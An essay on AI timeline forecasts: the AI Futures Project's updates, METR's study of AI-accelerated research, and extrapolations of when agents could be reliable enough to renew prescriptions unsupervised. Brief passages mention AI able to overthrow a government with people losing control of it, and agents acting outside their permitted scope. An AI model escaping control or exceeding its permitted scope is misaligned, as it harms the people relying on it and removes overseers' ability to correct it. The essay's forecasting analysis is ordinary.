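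Some evidence suggests that the gains spread further. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Nobody outside the company has audited the figure, and even a vague coding request usually produces a program that someone can run. At OpenAI, by contrast, the length of research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time seems to have barely grown between March and October, although its models kept improving on benchmarks.

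Agents could also speed up research on reliability. They could simulate thousands of patients, search old transcripts for near misses and look for cases that fool the clinic's agent. Developers would then find rare failures sooner, and finding them is one of the main difficulties in training a very reliable agent. But doctors would still have to find any dangers that all the agents overlook.

At the pace in OpenAI's records, the chance of success on its two-to-four-hour tasks would reach 99.99% in a little over five years. If the pace doubled every year and the gains carried over fully to reliability, it would take a little over two years. The clinic's 300-day trial wouldn't get any shorter, so its share of the total wait would rise from about a seventh to more than a quarter.

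A clinic or regulator could test whether reliability is improving faster by running every new model on the same private set of difficult cases and counting the dangerous errors. If those errors fell no faster in 2026 than in 2025, Anthropic's doubled pace has so far done little to bring unsupervised prescribing closer.

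## Forecasts and their track record

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's study of Anthropic. The most influential belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over its own development in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect something like this to happen in that year. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, had given later dates. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog that he thought the new dates were slightly too early.

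The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published three more views in November. He interviewed the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated the more skeptical Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and Patel defended his own predicted date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The oldest forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's pilot survey of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), summarized in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

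| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
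| Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | 16 August 2026 | Automated coder: a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments act to slow progress |
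| Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Experts and superforecasters | August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029, measured by effective compute | Medians of 20% and 8% | None stated |

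None of these forecasts gives a date for unsupervised work in which mistakes are dangerous. The closest is the forecast for automating all white-collar work, which would include renewing prescriptions, but that milestone compares AI with human experts and sets no maximum error rate.

The milestones for coding and research depend on what an employer would prefer, and an employer can prefer an AI that often fails. If an AI researcher runs a thousand experiments and ten lead to better models, the company may be delighted, but an agent with that success rate would be disastrous in a clinic. Christiano's milestone, a system able to overthrow a government, is even less relevant to whether a clinic could leave an agent unsupervised. Such a system could presumably renew prescriptions, but he thinks [people would probably lose control of it], so nobody should leave it unsupervised.

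Medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In August, Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance on it not arriving until after October 2070. Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected. Kokotajlo's probability for AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 is above 50%, about two and a half times Erdil's, but both think the chance is large enough to plan for.

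### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures model simulates the feedback loop between better AI and faster research, and measures progress in effective compute. The hardest input to estimate is how much effective compute an automated coder would need, which the group estimated in three ways in August.

One way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive is to extrapolate METR's time horizons until they are long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. METR points out that even a three-year horizon might mean either that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so they can't distinguish between the two.

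Another method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

The group prefers the third way, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

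The resulting date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo gained some confidence because all three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

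Halstead suggested that growth in coding uplift might slow if agents' honesty and judgment improve more slowly than their technical skill, because programmers would spend their time checking work that the agents had finished long before. He also thought the model's forecast was too confident, and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### Why the acceleration surprised the forecasters

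Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

The model's structure suggests why. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced it, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it allowed for less acceleration before that point. In the earlier example of a researcher waiting for experiments, doubling the researcher's speed sped up overall progress by only 17%. If engineers were about twice as fast in August, as Kokotajlo thought, overall progress was still far from a 1.7-fold speedup.

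Lifland and colleagues tested several explanations for the error and reached no strong conclusion. Others were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The group then used several new methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

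| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
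| Run the AI Futures model and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The dates cluster in 2027 partly because the methods use some of the same evidence. Several use Anthropic's own data, including the staff reports that METR considers very weak. If those data exaggerate the acceleration, several of the dates should be later.

Keeping only some of the model's runs is also a problem because the remaining runs come from a part of the model originally considered very unlikely, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. Someone who fully trusted the August model would need strong evidence to accept the faster runs. METR's findings would raise a 4% probability to 50% only if they were 24 times as likely with the large speedup as without it.

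Such a large surprise is also a reason to trust the August model less, and the February 2027 date comes from that same model. When the group also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the actual acceleration since May had been slower than in most of the remaining runs.

Christiano arrives at an early date by comparing AI research with mathematics. He argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He acknowledges that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power.

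### Objections to a 2027 date

Anthropic's acceleration may be less dramatic than the forecasts assume. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual level, a model by Greenblatt would predict 1.24 times as much overall progress with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli considers such growth likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

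Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. Under the same model, if AI made a company's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best AI. The median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up only 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

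That estimate is probably too low. OpenAI asked its researchers to compare today's best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answers leave out the gain from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli himself expects the true gain to be somewhat higher. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with a sevenfold gain, let alone the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls.

Google's recent progress is another reason to doubt that better internal AI gives a company a decisive advantage in research. Six months ago, Google's public models looked much weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. With such an advantage at work, Google should have fallen further behind, but it has largely caught up. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google may still trail on unreleased models.

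Even a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to AI that can do everyone's job. Tadepalli finds it plausible that developers would first have to collect data in other fields, and METR's study contains no evidence on that step. At the clinic, for example, an AI that designs excellent training methods may still need thousands of reviewed renewals to learn which details doctors care about.

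Naam criticizes the forecasts by comparing them with what agents do now. He calculates that the real tasks agents can complete are less than a hundredth as long as the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. But *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times could differ greatly from times at work, so part of the hundredfold gap comes from comparing two different measures.

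According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a physicist who writes as titotal made a more general complaint, that the model behind *AI 2027* had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. The group replied that it never asked anyone to trust the model completely. That is fair, but its newer model has since done badly on an important test, so the exact months it predicts deserve little weight.

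### A conditional forecast for dependable agents

The same kind of extrapolation can give a rough date for reliability. METR's November update suggests that the best agents complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the number of times the horizon must double before agents succeed on such tasks with probability *p* is

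doublings = −log<sub>2</sub>(log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*))

This gives 6.1 doublings for 99% success, 9.4 for 99.9% and 12.8 for 99.99%. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% in October 2028, after 22 months. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original chart, they would reach it in July 2030, after 43 months.

A different success curve would make these dates later. The table gives times for the constant-hazard, logistic and Weibull curves compared earlier, assuming each keeps its shape as agents improve. The shorter time in each cell is based on the 3.6-month doubling time, and the longer one on the seven-month doubling time.

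| Curve | 99% success | 99.9% success | 99.99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 22 to 43 months | 34 to 66 months | 46 to 89 months |
| Logistic | 28 to 55 months | 42 to 83 months | 57 to 110 months |
| Weibull | 32 to 62 months | 49 to 96 months | 67 to 129 months |

Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years. If he is right, forecasts of up to about 48 months are believable, which includes every 99% figure but only one of the 99.99% figures. The longest forecasts go past 2036, and nobody has a sound basis for extending a trend that far.

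The dates are much earlier for shorter tasks, because each halving of task length means one fewer doubling is needed. A prescription renewal that takes a nurse five minutes is 480 times shorter than a working week, so it needs 8.9 fewer doublings. Under a constant hazard, agents would need 14 to 27 months to reach 99.99% on such a task. They would need 25 to 48 months under the logistic curve and 34 to 67 under the Weibull curve.

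The five-minute figures are less reliable than they look. In the reanalysis of METR's data, task length barely predicted difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Agents may also have a minimum failure rate that longer horizons would not remove, and developers would have to find and fix those failures separately.

Progress might also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, then under a constant hazard, agents would reach 99.9% on week-long tasks in 23 months instead of 34. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect roughly this acceleration, but it is currently an assumption rather than a measured trend.

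### What the calculation leaves out

The curves describe tidy software tasks, and clinical work is messier. If agents' horizons were 33 times shorter in a clinic, as Naam estimates they are in OpenAI's research, agents would need five more doublings, which would add 18 months at the faster pace or 35 at the slower one. A threefold gap would add about six or 11 months, respectively.

The clinic then has to show that the agent works, which takes 300 days at a hundred renewals a day. On the logistic curve, with the 33-fold gap and a trial that starts only after development ends, the total for a five-minute renewal is about 53 months at the faster pace, so the trial would end in spring 2031. At the slower pace, it would end in September 2034.

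These totals could also be far too long. They are calculated as if every failure were dangerous, but an agent can fail harmlessly by asking a doctor about a case it could have handled. If only one failure in a hundred is dangerous, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time meets the clinic's limit of one dangerous error in 10,000. Assuming a constant hazard and equal performance on software and clinical work, today's best agents would succeed that often on five-minute tasks. Knowing whether real failures are mostly harmless would therefore help the clinic more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

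An agent can act outside its permitted scope however long its time horizon is. Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended. If such a system arrives in 2027, regulators could become less willing to let agents work alone.

Permission also doesn't follow a regular trend that forecasters can extrapolate. Utah granted narrow permission before most of the evidence existed, while another state might wait ten years. The delay from a deliberate slowdown would be more predictable. If companies halved the pace of progress for two years, they would lose one year of progress at the old pace.

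### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

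Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which version of the forecast the grader uses. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

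The speedup of AI research was only 17% of the prediction by the group's own estimate, according to a critique in the newsletter Second Thoughts. This was partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. Nine months later, the group put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. The group now bases its forecast on this speedup, the measure on which its view has changed most.

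The scenario was faster than the team's median forecast, so a pace of 75% does not mean they were badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and that other team members had later dates. It suggested treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

### Forecasts that came too late or too early

Some earlier forecasts seem to have erred in the other direction, by predicting dates that were too late. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report gave a median estimate of 2053 for when there would be enough computing power for AI as capable as people. Tom Davidson's 2023 version accounted for AI's help with its own development and gave 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even 2043 now seems late, although nobody can score either forecast until AI reaches that level.

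Both forecasts came close on spending and on the price of computing power but badly underestimated improvements in method. Those improvements were 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%, according to a passage from that essay quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and growth of 200% multiplies it by 243, so one wrong input can make a careful model's forecast badly wrong.

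Groups of forecasters have had mixed results. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The history of self-driving cars is a reason not to be optimistic about reliability in particular, since Waymo took about nine years after Karpathy's perfect ride to complete a million driverless miles.

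Institutions are harder to predict than benchmarks. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and then agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Forecasting when AI agents will prescribe unsupervised requires both kinds of prediction, so forecasters with excellent technical records may have no special insight into what a medical board will do.

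In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that predicted full coding automation several years later than its previous forecast, but three updates in 2026 moved the project's dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was the first of these, in April.

| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
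| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, Lifland moved his median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, the more demanding milestone, from about 2030 to 2027. A hospital should not decide when to hire fewer doctors based on a date that can shift by three years after one report, although changing a forecast in response to new evidence is good practice and the group explains its reasons better than most.

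### The trend and the milestone

In April, Kokotajlo revised both his estimate of the trend and his view of what the automated coder milestone requires. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

A rough calculation separates the effects of the faster trend and the easier milestone. Suppose the best agent in April could complete 80% of one-hour tasks, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 44 months at the new pace. The faster trend therefore shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the easier milestone shortens it by another six.

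Forty-four months from April 2026 is December 2029, a year and a half later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median. Assuming that doublings keep getting shorter could close that gap. If each took 10% less time than the last, the agent would reach a one-year horizon in 27 months, or July 2028. With a 5% reduction, it would take 34 months. METR warns that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to this assumption, on which there is little data.

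More measurements will gradually reduce uncertainty about the trend. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027 that anyone will be able to check, including robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam. Measurements can't settle what reliability standard the clinic's milestone should require. On week-long tasks, assuming a constant hazard, raising the standard from 99% to 99.99% delays the milestone by 24 months at the faster doubling time. That is slightly more than the 21 months that the slower doubling time adds at 99%. Regulators and doctors could choose the standard now, before any agent can meet it.
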